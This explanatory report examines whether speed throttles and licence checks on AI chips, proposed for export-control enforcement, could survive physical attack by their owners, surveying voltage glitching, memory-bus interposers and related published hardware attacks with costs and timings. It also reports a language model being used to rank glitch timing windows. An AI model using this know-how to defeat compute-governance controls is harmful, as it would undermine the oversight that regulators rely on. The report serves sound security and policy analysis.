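# Physical attacks on secure hardware and their cost to hobbyists, firms and states

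## What a throttle on an AI chip has to withstand

Secure hardware is electronic equipment designed to keep a secret or enforce a rule even when an attacker has physical possession of it. Bank cards, pay-television decoders and games consoles all contain some. For decades, attackers have disturbed the power supply of such devices, recorded the radio noise their chips give off, or opened the chip package and worked on the silicon itself. More recently, researchers and policy institutes have proposed building similar protections into AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. An AI chip could have a throttle, a limit on its computing speed enforced by its circuits or firmware (the low-level code that operates it). A regulator or manufacturer could lift the limit only for approved owners.

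Much of the interest in throttling AI chips comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got round the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip that ran very slowly without a renewed permission would be much less worth smuggling. There is also a commercial precedent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip they already have.

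The versions proposed for policy are less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, and the US Chip Security Act covers a chip's location and does not limit its speed. In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiations were still going on, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected a final text in December.

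### The owner as attacker

A throttle has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who can keep the chip on a bench, unobserved, for as long as they like. They can cut its power at any time, attach instruments to it, and ruin a few chips while they learn. If they defeat the throttle, they gain the computing speed it withheld, on that chip and on every other chip they unlock.

A throttle can be worth having even if it is eventually broken, because AI chips age quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its launch. On that estimate, an attack that is ready two years after launch gives the attacker roughly eight months to two years of frontier work. This is a soft limit, because old chips still have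 other uses.

Most data-centre security assumes that the owner is defending the hardware. The owner locks the doors, installs the alarms and hires the guards, and the attackers are outsiders on the network or customers who rent part of the same machine. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes the security modules in which banks keep the keys that protect PINs. The difficult opponent there is the maintenance engineer, who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, and part of the defence is a guard who accompanies the engineer into the computer room. A guard would not protect a throttle on an AI chip in this way, because the throttle has to withstand the owner, who employs both the guard and the engineer.

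Today's AI chips are still designed on the older assumption. Nvidia built the security features of its H100, a widely used AI chip, so that several customers could safely share a cloud machine. According to a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, cited by Ansari, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processor, is the most common kind of AI chip.) *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports more generally that commercial designers of on-chip security do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Both reports describe what the designers set out to do, and only experiments can show how hard the features are to break in practice.

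Consumer electronics may be the closer precedent. *Tamper Resistance* credits much of the progress in smartcards to a long fight between pay-television companies and pirates who cloned their subscriber cards, and to similar fights over printer cartridges. In those cases too, attackers could buy the device in a shop and take it home.

### Licence, meter and throttling action

Kulp and colleagues split this kind of mechanism into three components, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same three. A licence is a digital message that permits a certain amount of computing, a meter measures what the chip does, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when no valid licence covers its use. The simplest case is a fixed speed cap, where the permission never changes and the meter only has to measure a rate.

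Petrie (2024) worked out one version in some detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence names the chip it is for, carries a serial number, and states how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is a little under six days at two billion cycles per second. The regulator signs the licence with a private key, a long secret number. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't be used to make a new one.

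When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance of cycles, it checks for a new licence. The device number in the licence must match the chip's own, the serial number must be higher than any the chip has accepted before, and the signature must be valid. If all three checks pass, the chip records the serial number, adds the licensed cycles to its allowance and counts down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. Halting is the harshest form of throttling. In the scheme Kulp and colleagues describe, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. A milder design could slow a single function, such as transfers to memory.

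The designer of a throttle must choose what to meter. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every chip counts them and they are a good proxy for time in use. The alternatives include arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips and energy. Chips already count many of these, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the existing counters are meant for tuning and debugging software, so the user can reset them. A throttle needs a meter that the user cannot reset. A limit on speed has a further weakness because it depends on measuring time, and an owner who tampers with the meter's reference clock can make a fast chip look slow. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks with one another, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several quantities at once, so that an attacker has to falsify them all consistently.

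The record of used licences also has to survive a power cut. If it sits in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save a copy, use up a licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, whose value can only increase. One way to build it is to burn a microscopic fuse for each licence, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With a hundred fuses and a three-year life, each licence would have to last about eleven days. Longer licences need fewer fuses, but they let an owner keep using the chip for longer after the regulator stops renewing. Petrie's alternative needs no record of used licences. The chip generates a random number each time it starts and the regulator signs that number, so a permission from an earlier start does not work again.

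### Where the throttle could live

All of these steps are code or circuitry that the owner would like to replace. The obstacle is a root of trust, a small part of the chip that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Every other security check relies on its code and keys.

The quickest way to add a throttle is to put it in the firmware that the chip already runs. Petrie thought in 2024 that a robust version might take only about six months to write. Secure boot protects the firmware by letting each piece of code run at start-up only if its digital signature is valid. On the H100, a dedicated security device checks the firmware before the GPU may start from it. The manufacturer holds the signing key, so an owner cannot substitute their own firmware. They could still load an older version that the manufacturer signed before the throttle existed, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a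 stored minimum version number that can only increase. A regulator will want proof that this number has been raised on chips already sold. The chip can provide it through attestation, a statement of what the chip is and what software it runs, signed with the chip's own private key. The drawback is that the throttle depends heavily on a single comparison, the signature check, and if the owner can make that check give the wrong result, the chip will run whatever firmware they load.

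Fuses can hold the values such a scheme depends on, including the chip's identity, the minimum firmware version and the count of used licences. A manufacturer could also burn in a permanent speed limit at the factory, which would remove the need to renew licences or guard a regulator's key. But a circuit or code still has to read the fuse and act on its value, and the owner can attack the reading without altering the fuse.

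A secure element is a small, separate chip built to hold keys and resist physical attack, like the one in a bank card. CNAS proposes adding a similar hardened security module to every data-centre AI chip, which would block operation unless the firmware is up to date and, where the rules require one, a licence is in force. The module would have its own root of trust and keys, and could sign attestations. Because it is small and does little, engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than a whole processor. O'Gara and colleagues caution that the module's output is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the module sits outside the AI chip, its output also has to travel over a connection, and an owner may find it easier to forge that output than to break the module.

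A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a main processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The host computer that feeds work to the AI chips could run the licence check and the meter inside a TEE. The processor uses internal keys to sign a record of the software it has loaded, which a distant regulator can verify. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE can prove that the approved software ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else, so it works as a throttle only if the AI chip will not run at full speed without it. Processor makers also exclude physical attacks from their guarantees for TEEs.

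Finally, the throttle could be part of the AI chip's own circuits, either in one block or, as Petrie has proposed elsewhere, in thousands of small locks spread across the die (the piece of silicon). The public key and the checking logic would then be built into the circuits, there would be no firmware to replace, and the signals would never leave the chip. The drawback is delay, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work for chips with built-in hardware of this kind to displace the others in frontier development.

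### Four aims of an attack

In every one of these places the throttle does the same job. It checks a permission, relies on keys to tell real permissions from false ones, compares the permission with a record of use, and acts on the result through some physical circuit. An owner can go after any of these, which gives four aims:

- make the chip skip the check;
- steal a key and forge permission;
- falsify the meter, or roll it back to an earlier value;
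- alter the circuit so that the throttling action has no effect.

Nearly all the attacks on Petrie's list fall under one of them. Stockpiling is an exception, because an owner who hoards licences in case the regulator stops issuing them has not forged anything. The remedy is to change how the regulator issues licences.

The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A chip checks its licences with a public key, so an owner who reads it out gains nothing. The regulator holds the private key that signs licences, so no laboratory work on the chip will reveal it. The chip does hold the private key that signs its attestations. An owner with that key can make false statements in the chip's name, for instance that it runs the throttled firmware, or that it has used up its last licence and is due another. The regulator then issues a genuine licence on false evidence. If a designer saves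 effort by storing the same secret in every chip, extracting it from one chip compromises all of them.

Several types of physical attack use fault injection, which means causing a chip to make a chosen kind of error.

| Attack family | How it works | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Glitching | A brief disturbance of the voltage, clock or electromagnetic field causes an error at a critical moment | Skip the check |
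| Memory tapping | An interposer, a small board between a processor and its memory, lets the attacker observe or alter the traffic | Steal a key |
| Restoring old storage | The attacker puts back an earlier copy of the memory that records use | Roll back the meter |
| Side channels | Power use, timing or radiation gives away a key while the chip is using it | Steal a key |
| Lasers and probes | After decapsulation, the removal of the chip's package, light or fine needles act on the bare silicon | Skip the check or steal a key |
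| Circuit editing | A focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory instrument, cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale | Alter the circuit |
| Supply-chain sabotage | Someone plants a weakness during design or manufacture | Any of the four |

These families of attack differ greatly in how their costs divide between developing the attack once (the fixed cost) and applying it to each further chip (the per-chip cost). Stealing a shared secret is nearly all fixed cost, while circuit editing has to start again on every chip. Petrie therefore treats cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips as the most important, and a throttle can be useful even if a good laboratory can defeat it on a single chip.

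Attackers can also get in without a physical attack. Anderson's group spent about five years on the IBM 4758, a module that banks used, and never found a way through its hardware. The successful attacks on high-end modules that *Tamper Resistance* describes used flaws in their software and command sets. The cost of a physical attack is therefore best treated as an upper bound on the cost of defeating a throttle, because exploiting a programming mistake may be cheaper.

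### Hobbyists, firms and states

Whether a throttle is good enough depends on who is trying to remove it. Three adversaries cover most of the range: a hobbyist who can spend up to about $10,000, a firm that can spend up to about $1 billion but needs to keep the work secret, and a state with national laboratories.

These budgets are round numbers, and older classifications don't use budgets at all. In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. *Tamper Resistance* calls this scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders now rent the equipment that once distinguished funded organisations. That is a reason to classify attackers by budget, since what they can afford to hire matters more than what they own. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and expects the commercial actors to attack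 mostly through firmware and software. This seems to underestimate a firm with a whole data centre to unlock, which could easily pay for laboratory time.

The need for secrecy does limit what a firm can do. Petrie and Aarne argue that the risk of whistleblowers would confine the work to a small number of trusted employees, and that under random inspection a firm could tamper only in ways that are hard to detect, or only with the few chips it could plausibly report as lost. As an example of how many people can be involved in such a secret, they cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees. They suggest that a state working covertly might use hundreds of specialists, and that one that had openly abandoned an agreement might use thousands.

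Which kind of protection is useful also depends on whether the attacker needs secrecy. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant hardware as raising the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all, and reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker could afford to defeat, so both terms depend on who the attacker is. Tamper-evident hardware makes tampering visible afterwards, as a broken seal does. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to tampering, for example by erasing the keys the chip needs to run. Against a firm that fears discovery, a seal and an occasional inspector may be enough. A broken seal will not deter a state that has openly renounced its commitments, so the hardware has to resist the attack or disable the chip before the attack succeeds.

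## Glitching: disturbing the voltage, the clock or the electromagnetic field

Glitching is the cheapest known way to make a chip skip a check. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage, its clock or the electromagnetic field around it. The parts for two successful attacks on AMD processors, one in a server and one in a car, cost about $42 and $100. Finding a disturbance that causes the right error costs more than the parts, and most defences against glitching make that search longer.

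### How a disturbance becomes an error

At each tick of a processor's clock, or clock edge, small storage cells called registers capture whatever values have reached their inputs. Between two edges, signals leave the registers, pass through chains of transistors that add, compare or select, and arrive at the next registers. They have to arrive and settle before the next edge. At two billion cycles per second, that leaves half a nanosecond. Engineers write the condition as

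t_path + t_setup ≤ T

where t_path is the time a signal takes through the logic, t_setup is the short time for which it must hold steady before the edge, and T is the time between edges. Designers leave a margin, so that in normal conditions even the slowest path on the chip meets the condition.

A glitch uses up the timing margin. Transistors drive their outputs more weakly when the voltage falls, so a dip in the supply lengthens the path delay t_path. An early clock edge shortens the clock period T. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip induces currents in its wiring that disturb the voltages there. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that during a voltage dip the register captures an incorrect or unstable value. The supply then returns to normal and the chip continues from the wrong value, usually without lasting damage.

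The effect of a glitch depends on what the chip was doing at the time. An addition may give the wrong sum, and a chip that was fetching an instruction may execute a different instruction or in effect skip it. Skipping matters most for secure boot. A typical start-up program checks whether a signature is valid and then reaches a single conditional jump, which leads to an error routine if the signature is bad. If the chip skips that jump, it goes on to the next instruction, which starts the firmware. A longer key would not help, because the attack does not depend on breaking the signature's mathematics. Christian Werling, who used the method on a Tesla, said in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* that the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code".

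Most glitches don't cause a useful error. If a glitch is too weak, the program runs normally, and if it is too strong, the chip crashes. An attacker has to find the narrow range of strengths in between and time the glitch to hit the right instruction.

### Voltage, clock and field compared

| Method | Access needed | Precision | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | The chip's power supply on the circuit board, or the link to its voltage regulator | Good in time, but affects everything on the same supply | About $42 (AMD server chips, 2021) to $100 (Tesla, 2023) |
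| Clock | An external clock that the chip uses directly | Can single out one clock cycle | Similar low-cost electronics |
| Electromagnetic | The surface of the package, with no electrical contact | Can target one region of the chip | A pulse generator, a probe and a means of positioning it, so usually dearer |

All the main cases that follow used voltage glitching. The attacker must work out which of a board's several supply lines feeds the processor that runs the check, and the capacitors that smooth that line also weaken the glitch. But large processors have made it easier to change the voltage. To save energy, they continually adjust their own voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the board, and an attacker who taps into that link can send commands too.

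Clock glitching suits small microcontrollers that run directly from an external clock. Large chips generate their fast clock internally from a slower reference, so an attacker outside the package has little direct control over individual cycles. Large chips can still have related weaknesses. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how Xbox 360 hackers found that a very short pulse on the reset line only partly reset the processor, and used this to skip a signature check.

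The same paper describes electromagnetic set-ups as comparatively sophisticated, although it cites a 2020 design for a cheap one. The attacker has to find the best probe position as well as the right time and strength for the pulse. *SoK* (2025), an introductory survey, reports that researchers have automated this search with genetic algorithms, which generate new settings from the best ones found so far. The method matters to designers because it needs no access to the power supply. Moving the voltage regulator inside the chip would remove the easiest route for a voltage glitch, but an electromagnetic pulse from outside could still cause errors. Lasers can be even more precise, but they require opening the chip's package.

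### Why the right moment is the expensive part

An attacker can find the right glitch strength fairly quickly, because a glitch that does nothing was too weak and one that crashes the chip was probably too strong. The right timing is harder to find because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, a miss does not show whether the vulnerable moment is earlier or later. The check may take up a tiny fraction of the start-up, and the attacker may have to try every moment in turn, restarting the chip each time.

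Once the settings are known, the wait for a success follows from two numbers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attacker makes r attempts per second, the average wait is

1 / (p × r) seconds.

How long a glitching attack takes depends partly on luck. If attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding within the average wait, and needs three times as long for a 95% chance. Bittner and colleagues note that a glitch that works 1% of the time but can be tried hundreds of times per second is better than one that works 10% of the time at three tries per second. At a hundred tries per second, the less reliable glitch succeeds about once a second, while the more reliable one takes over three seconds on average. How quickly a chip can restart therefore matters as much as how reliable the glitch is. A check at the very beginning of start-up is a convenient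 target because the attacker only has to reset the chip after a failure.

Requiring a second glitch in the same start-up multiplies the attacker's wait. Suppose that each glitch works 1% of the time and an attempt takes three seconds. One glitch then needs 100 attempts on average, or five minutes. Two need 10,000 attempts, a little over eight hours, and three need a million, or about 35 days. This is why designers might make a chip repeat its important checks. The calculation assumes that the glitches succeed independently, but one longer disturbance may upset two identical checks placed side by side.

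The effect on the initial search can be even larger. To test a setting for the second glitch, the attacker needs the first to have worked in the same start-up, so if the first works 1% of the time, only one attempt in a hundred tests the second. If the attacker can't tell from outside the chip whether the first glitch worked, they have to search both timings together, and a thousand candidate moments for each glitch become a million combinations.

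Random delays are a weaker defence but are easy to add. If a random delay spreads the check over fifty possible moments, a glitch at a fixed time will hit it only one time in fifty, so a successful attack takes fifty times longer on average. An attacker can recover some of that time by finding a signal that the chip emits after the delay and timing the glitch from it.

### Nvidia's Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues describe the search in unusual detail. Their target, the Tegra X2, is an Nvidia processor from 2016 that combines a GPU with general-purpose cores. Tesla used it for driver assistance and Mercedes-Benz for infotainment. Attackers had already used voltage glitches to break the security of its predecessor in the Nintendo Switch, and the team wanted to know whether that was a coincidence.

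They found that the X2's permanent start-up code contains a loader which Nvidia uses to analyse faulty chips. It accepts a program over a simple serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking any signature. Fuses disable the loader on chips that leave the factory. But the start-up code has to read the fuses to determine whether to skip the loader, and a glitch at that step enabled the loader without changing the fuses. A fuse-based throttle would need glitch-resistant code or circuitry to read the fuse.

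The team first estimated that a single sweep through the 8.6 million possible moments would take about eight and a half days. The sweep could still fail, because even the right glitch might work less than 1% of the time. The team then found an externally visible event that happened soon after the fuse check, which made the window about 39 times shorter. There were now fewer moments to try and each attempt finished sooner, so the sweep time fell by roughly the square of that factor, to about eight minutes. The first two successes came after about eight hours of automatic running. With the settings narrowed around those successes, the glitch worked within ten seconds, and usually within two.

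Nearly all of the effort thus went into developing the attack. The equipment was a programmable-logic board and a few cheap components, but the researchers also had to write test programs, work out the structure of the start-up code, and compare it with leaked source code from a related Nvidia chip. Another owner with the published results could skip much of this work. The team extracted the start-up code and the keys for the next stage of firmware. They also argued that a small implant could repeat the glitch at every start with little delay, as Team Xecuter had already shown with an implant for the Switch.

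Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that earlier Tegra chips were also vulnerable. For products already in use, it suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with resistant epoxy and metal shielding, and building capacitors into the board where an attacker cannot remove them. The researchers replied that someone who wants to exploit a single chip could move it to a circuit board of their own design. This might be more of an obstacle for an owner with a hundred thousand chips, who would have to repeat the work for each one.

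Countermeasures inside the chip are harder to remove. Designers can make the code check a condition twice, represent "yes" and "no" by values that differ in many bits, and keep a running count to detect skipped steps. Bittner and colleagues saw most of these techniques in the leaked code for the Tegra X1+, a revised version of the X2's predecessor, but the X2 did not have them. Nvidia evidently knew of these defences but had not used them in every product. Nvidia told the team that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, but this assurance did not cover the data-centre GPUs on which a throttle would run.

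### AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's server processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which acts as the root of trust. It starts first, checks the firmware and manages the keys for AMD's trusted execution environment, which encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked this core on all three generations of server chip that then supported this encryption.

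The attack again targeted a single comparison. The Secure Processor loads a public key from an ordinary memory chip on the board and compares its hash, a digital fingerprint, with one fixed in the silicon. If the hashes match, it uses the key to check all later firmware. The researchers substituted their own key, signed their firmware with it, and glitched the comparison. Not counting the server, their equipment cost about $42: about $30 for a microcontroller and $12 for a programmer for the memory chip.

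Each attempt took just over three seconds, or about 1,100 attempts an hour, and most of that time was spent waiting until the processor could be reset. A longer enforced wait would slow the attack proportionally, with little inconvenience to honest users, who rarely restart. Manual preparation took around half an hour per chip, and the first success came in under six hours on every chip. With refined settings, the success rate was 0.197% on the oldest generation and 0.129% on the newest. The formula above gives average waits of 27 and 41 minutes, while the researchers reported 13.5 and 46.5. They warn that successes were not spread evenly over time, so an attacker might wait longer than either figure. The newest chip underwent 486,695 attempts in total, with 170 successes, which would take nearly 18 days of continuous running at the same pace.

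The attack had two results that bear on a throttle. First, the researchers ran their own firmware on the processor, which could ignore restrictions that the genuine firmware enforced. They note that the microcontroller is small enough to stay inside a normal server case and repeat the glitch at each start. Second, they extracted the secrets from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With these, an attacker can forge attestations from anywhere, even if the secrets came from a different chip in another data centre. The researchers concluded that remote attestation for this feature was broken on all three generations.

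AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by tying each key to the firmware's version number, so that an update would make old keys useless. This failed because the researchers' own program could declare the highest possible version number, which let them derive the keys for every version. They proposed deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead, so that an attacker's program would produce a key that no verifier recognises. One drawback is that every update, however minor, would change the key. For a throttle, this remedy would protect the regulator's inspection of the chip, but it would not stop the attacker's firmware from running the chip at full speed.

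Buhren and Krachenfels were sceptical of defences that focus on the voltage regulator. Encrypting or authenticating its commands would not help, because an attacker can replace the regulator. They were more hopeful about detectors, which are circuits on the chip that monitor the supply and shut the chip down if they detect a glitch. Smartcards commonly have them, and Nvidia has patented a version in which circuits on one supply monitor the voltage of another. But a detector responds only to certain shapes of disturbance, and others may cause an error without triggering it. Software checks also work against electromagnetic glitches, but they slow the program somewhat, and no existing model covers every fault they would have to catch.

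### Unlocking a Tesla

The 2023 use of the AMD attack on a Tesla is perhaps the closest precedent so far for removing a throttle. Tesla had begun to use an AMD processor of the oldest vulnerable generation in its infotainment computers. It also sells cars with heated rear seats and battery capacity that software locks until the buyer pays a fee. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) treated the car's owner as the attacker. They used the glitch to take control of the infotainment computer, then changed the car's settings to switch on the rear seat heaters without paying. Werling estimated that the attack required some background in electronics, a soldering iron and about $100 of hardware, according to cur.at's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features*.

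The glitch lasted only until the next restart. The researchers report that Tesla was relieved about this, but it gave less protection than it seems to, because the changed setting survived a restart and the computer seldom restarts anyway. Many AI chips in a data centre would also seldom restart, so an operator could glitch a chip once and run it for weeks. A throttle that checks its licence regularly, using code that the attacker cannot replace, would force the operator to repeat the attack more often.

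Tesla had a better defence for the seat heaters. A separate microcontroller, the gateway, stores the car's configuration, and from software release 2022.44 it would change the seat-heater setting only after receiving a valid signature. An attacker who controlled the infotainment computer would then also need a weakness in the gateway. The researchers' demonstration worked because their car ran an earlier release. This supports the case for putting a throttle's permission check in a separate security module, provided that the main chip cannot bypass the check.

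Werling and colleagues also concluded that locking hardware by software increases the incentive to hack it. Most people have no reason to attack their own car's boot process, but a lock on something they have already bought gives them one.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft treated the owner as the main threat when it designed the Xbox One, launched in 2013. Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and recover the money from games, so piracy directly cuts their income. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports a talk in which Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the console, said the goal was to make any modification that allowed piracy cost more than ten games, or about $600. The designers did not try to resist attackers who would spend heavily on laboratory tools. They judged that altering the silicon of the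 main processor would not be worthwhile for a pirate, and they trusted nothing outside that chip. Chen (2019) says in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the system had to assume that data from the flash memory, the hard drive and even the working memory might be false.

All of this depended on the permanent start-up code of the console's security processor, which had only about 19 kilobytes of executable instructions. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft built it to withstand several targeted glitches, with random pauses, redundant checks and detection of power-supply irregularities. It also had no working debugging connections through which an outsider could watch it run.

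In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security with two voltage glitches in a single start-up. The first made the processor skip the code that switches on memory protection. The second disturbed a routine that copies data from flash memory, so that the processor jumped to instructions Gaasedelen had placed in the data. He could not observe the program directly, so he inferred its progress from its power use and other faint signals. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives the success rate of each glitch as about 1%, or one in 10,000 for the pair, and reports that finding reliable settings took millions of runs. At three seconds per attempt, as in the AMD attack, every million runs would take 35 days. The attack gave Gaasedelen complete control over the console's software. Schneier (2026) relays in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that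 Microsoft cannot patch the vulnerability, because the affected code is part of the silicon.

The attack is less clear evidence of how well each defence works. The random pauses and redundancy slowed the attack but did not prevent it. The detectors may not have been properly tested. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that the attack works only on the first version of the chip, and that later versions switched on anti-glitching circuits that had not been ready for the early units. A forum comment is weak evidence, but Semiconductor Engineering also reports that the impact is limited to early hardware, and Weston's slides *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) list glitch protection as a feature of the later Xbox One X.

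A throttle that lasted twelve years would be a success, since it would far outlast the chip's usefulness at the frontier. The same design can't be counted on to last that long on an AI chip, however. TechSpot calls Gaasedelen's work the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, so someone may have breached them earlier in private and kept quiet. More importantly, an attacker has more to gain from an AI chip. A pirate saves the price of some games, while the owner of a throttled AI chip could recover nearly all of its computing speed, and then do the same on thousands more. By Microsoft's own reasoning, an attack has to cost more than the attacker gains, and the $600 per chip that would put off a gamer would hardly matter to a firm with a data centre.

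### Automating the search

If search is the main expense, better search methods will make glitching cheaper. Researchers have used machine learning and genetic algorithms to guide the search for some years. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues described the most recent example, GlitchLab, a commercial platform from the test-equipment maker Keysight. It chooses a glitch, applies it to a real chip, classifies the result and uses it to choose the next glitch.

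The improvement comes from using more of the information in each failed attempt. Many earlier programs reduced each result to a single score, so a chip that carried on normally and a chip that crashed could score about equally badly. GlitchLab records these as separate outcomes. One of its two search programs, RL-Q, treats them as "too weak" and "too strong" and narrows its search to the settings between them, while dividing its attempts among the time windows that look most promising. The other, SOBAS, works without this assumption and uses the accumulated results to estimate how likely each outcome is at a given setting.

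The team tried both search programs on three units of a training board, with code that encrypted data, checked a password and ran a loop. Both programs found the target fault in every trial. Median times ranged from 2.2 seconds, for RL-Q on the loop, to about 2.4 minutes, for SOBAS on the password. The password test is the most relevant to a throttle, because accepting a wrong password is much like accepting an invalid licence. In that test, RL-Q needed 698 attempts and 34 seconds to find a first success. SOBAS took longer but was much better at repeating the fault, which it produced in 3.4% of its attempts, compared with 0.16% for RL-Q. At around 20 attempts per second, SOBAS would bypass the password check every second or two.

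These times leave out much of the work in a real attack. The board had no protection against glitches, and the researchers had already connected their equipment to its power supply. The program under attack also sent a signal to mark the start of the operation, which a commercial product would not do. The researchers started timing only after narrowing the range of possible moments for the glitch by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Two general-purpose search programs took up to 1,237 times as long, or failed, but they had to search the full range, so the ratio overstates the advantage of the new methods.

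The researchers also gave Grok 4.6, a language model from xAI, measurements of the chip's power use and asked it to rank the time windows in which a glitch was most likely to work. On two sets of measurements of the encryption program, its ranking led to a fault after 18 and 84 attempts, compared with 129 and 205 for a simple ranking by signal strength. On one set for the password check, it succeeded after 164 attempts, while the simple ranking had failed after 2,500. On another set both rankings missed the right window, and on the loop the simple ranking was faster. The model's ranking was therefore better in three of the five cases, and it helps with only one step of the attack.

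Methods like these would probably help most where an attacker needs very large numbers of tuning runs, as Gaasedelen did. They help less against random delays and repeated checks, because even with perfect settings the attacker still has to wait for a start-up in which the random delays line up and every glitch works. A designer who expects good settings to become easy to find should judge a throttle by how long an attack takes once the best settings are known, and give little weight to how hard they are to find.

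## Tapping and altering memory outside the processor

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules, separate circuit boards that plug into slots beside the processor. The traffic between them crosses exposed metal contacts, so an owner can put an interposer into the slot and observe or change it. TEEs encrypt the data they send to memory, which should make the traffic useless to an eavesdropper. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers bypassed this encryption on current Intel and AMD servers without breaking the cipher, using equipment that cost between $10 and $1,000. They exploited the lack of two protections that designers had dropped so that the encryption could cover large memories.

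Nearly all of this work concerns three TEEs. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud customers rent.

### Equal ciphertexts and old ciphertexts

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the cipher takes the physical address as an extra input, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. In symbols,

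C = E_K(A, D)

where D is the data, A is the address, K is a key that stays inside the processor, and C is the ciphertext that travels to the memory module. Nothing on the right-hand side changes between one write and the next unless the data does.

Suppose a program stores the result of a licence check at one address, where "valid" encrypts to 8F21 and "expired" to 03C7. An observer who sees 8F21 until the licence runs out and 03C7 afterwards can work out what both values mean without the key. This matters more when the data is secret. If a program copies the digits of a secret number to the same address one after another, each digit value has its own ciphertext, and an observer who has matched ciphertexts to digits can read the number.

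These TEEs also do not guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor cannot confirm that memory has returned the latest value written. Suppose a meter shows 500 licensed hours on Monday, stored as 5D90, and 20 hours on Friday, stored as B14E. The owner can put 5D90 back without having the key or knowing what the stored value means, and the processor will decrypt it to 500 and carry on.

The earlier version of SGX, for PCs, had both protections. Its encryption varied with every write, and the processor kept a version number for each block of memory. The version numbers were also in memory, so further numbers protected them, in a tree whose top stayed inside the processor, where an attacker could not replace it. This limited how much memory SGX could protect. In 2019 the limit was 128 MB, of which programs could use 93.5 MB. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave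 up these protections on servers to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. At 64 bytes per block, 128 MB holds about two million blocks and 1 TB holds about 17 billion. Each block would need a version number, and each write to a block would have to update its number and those above it in the tree.

### What the attacks cost

The first practical attack of this kind is usually priced at $170,000. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) describes an attack on the PC version of SGX. The encryption was sound, so the team ignored the data and recorded the addresses, which a memory module has to receive unencrypted. A spell checker looks up each word at a particular place in its dictionary, so the sequence of addresses reveals the text. To make more look-ups visible, the team altered Intel's driver software so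 that fewer stayed in the processor's internal cache. They recovered most of the sensitive data from a single run of the program.

The $170,000 was the purchase price of one signal analyser. Lee and colleagues also listed two others that an attacker could rent for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. A firm could already afford the attack in 2019, so the later fall in price matters most for hobbyists. The paper's list of likely attackers also includes users who want to extract licences from their own machines, and the owner of a throttled chip is in a similar position.

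The table compares this attack with its successors. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

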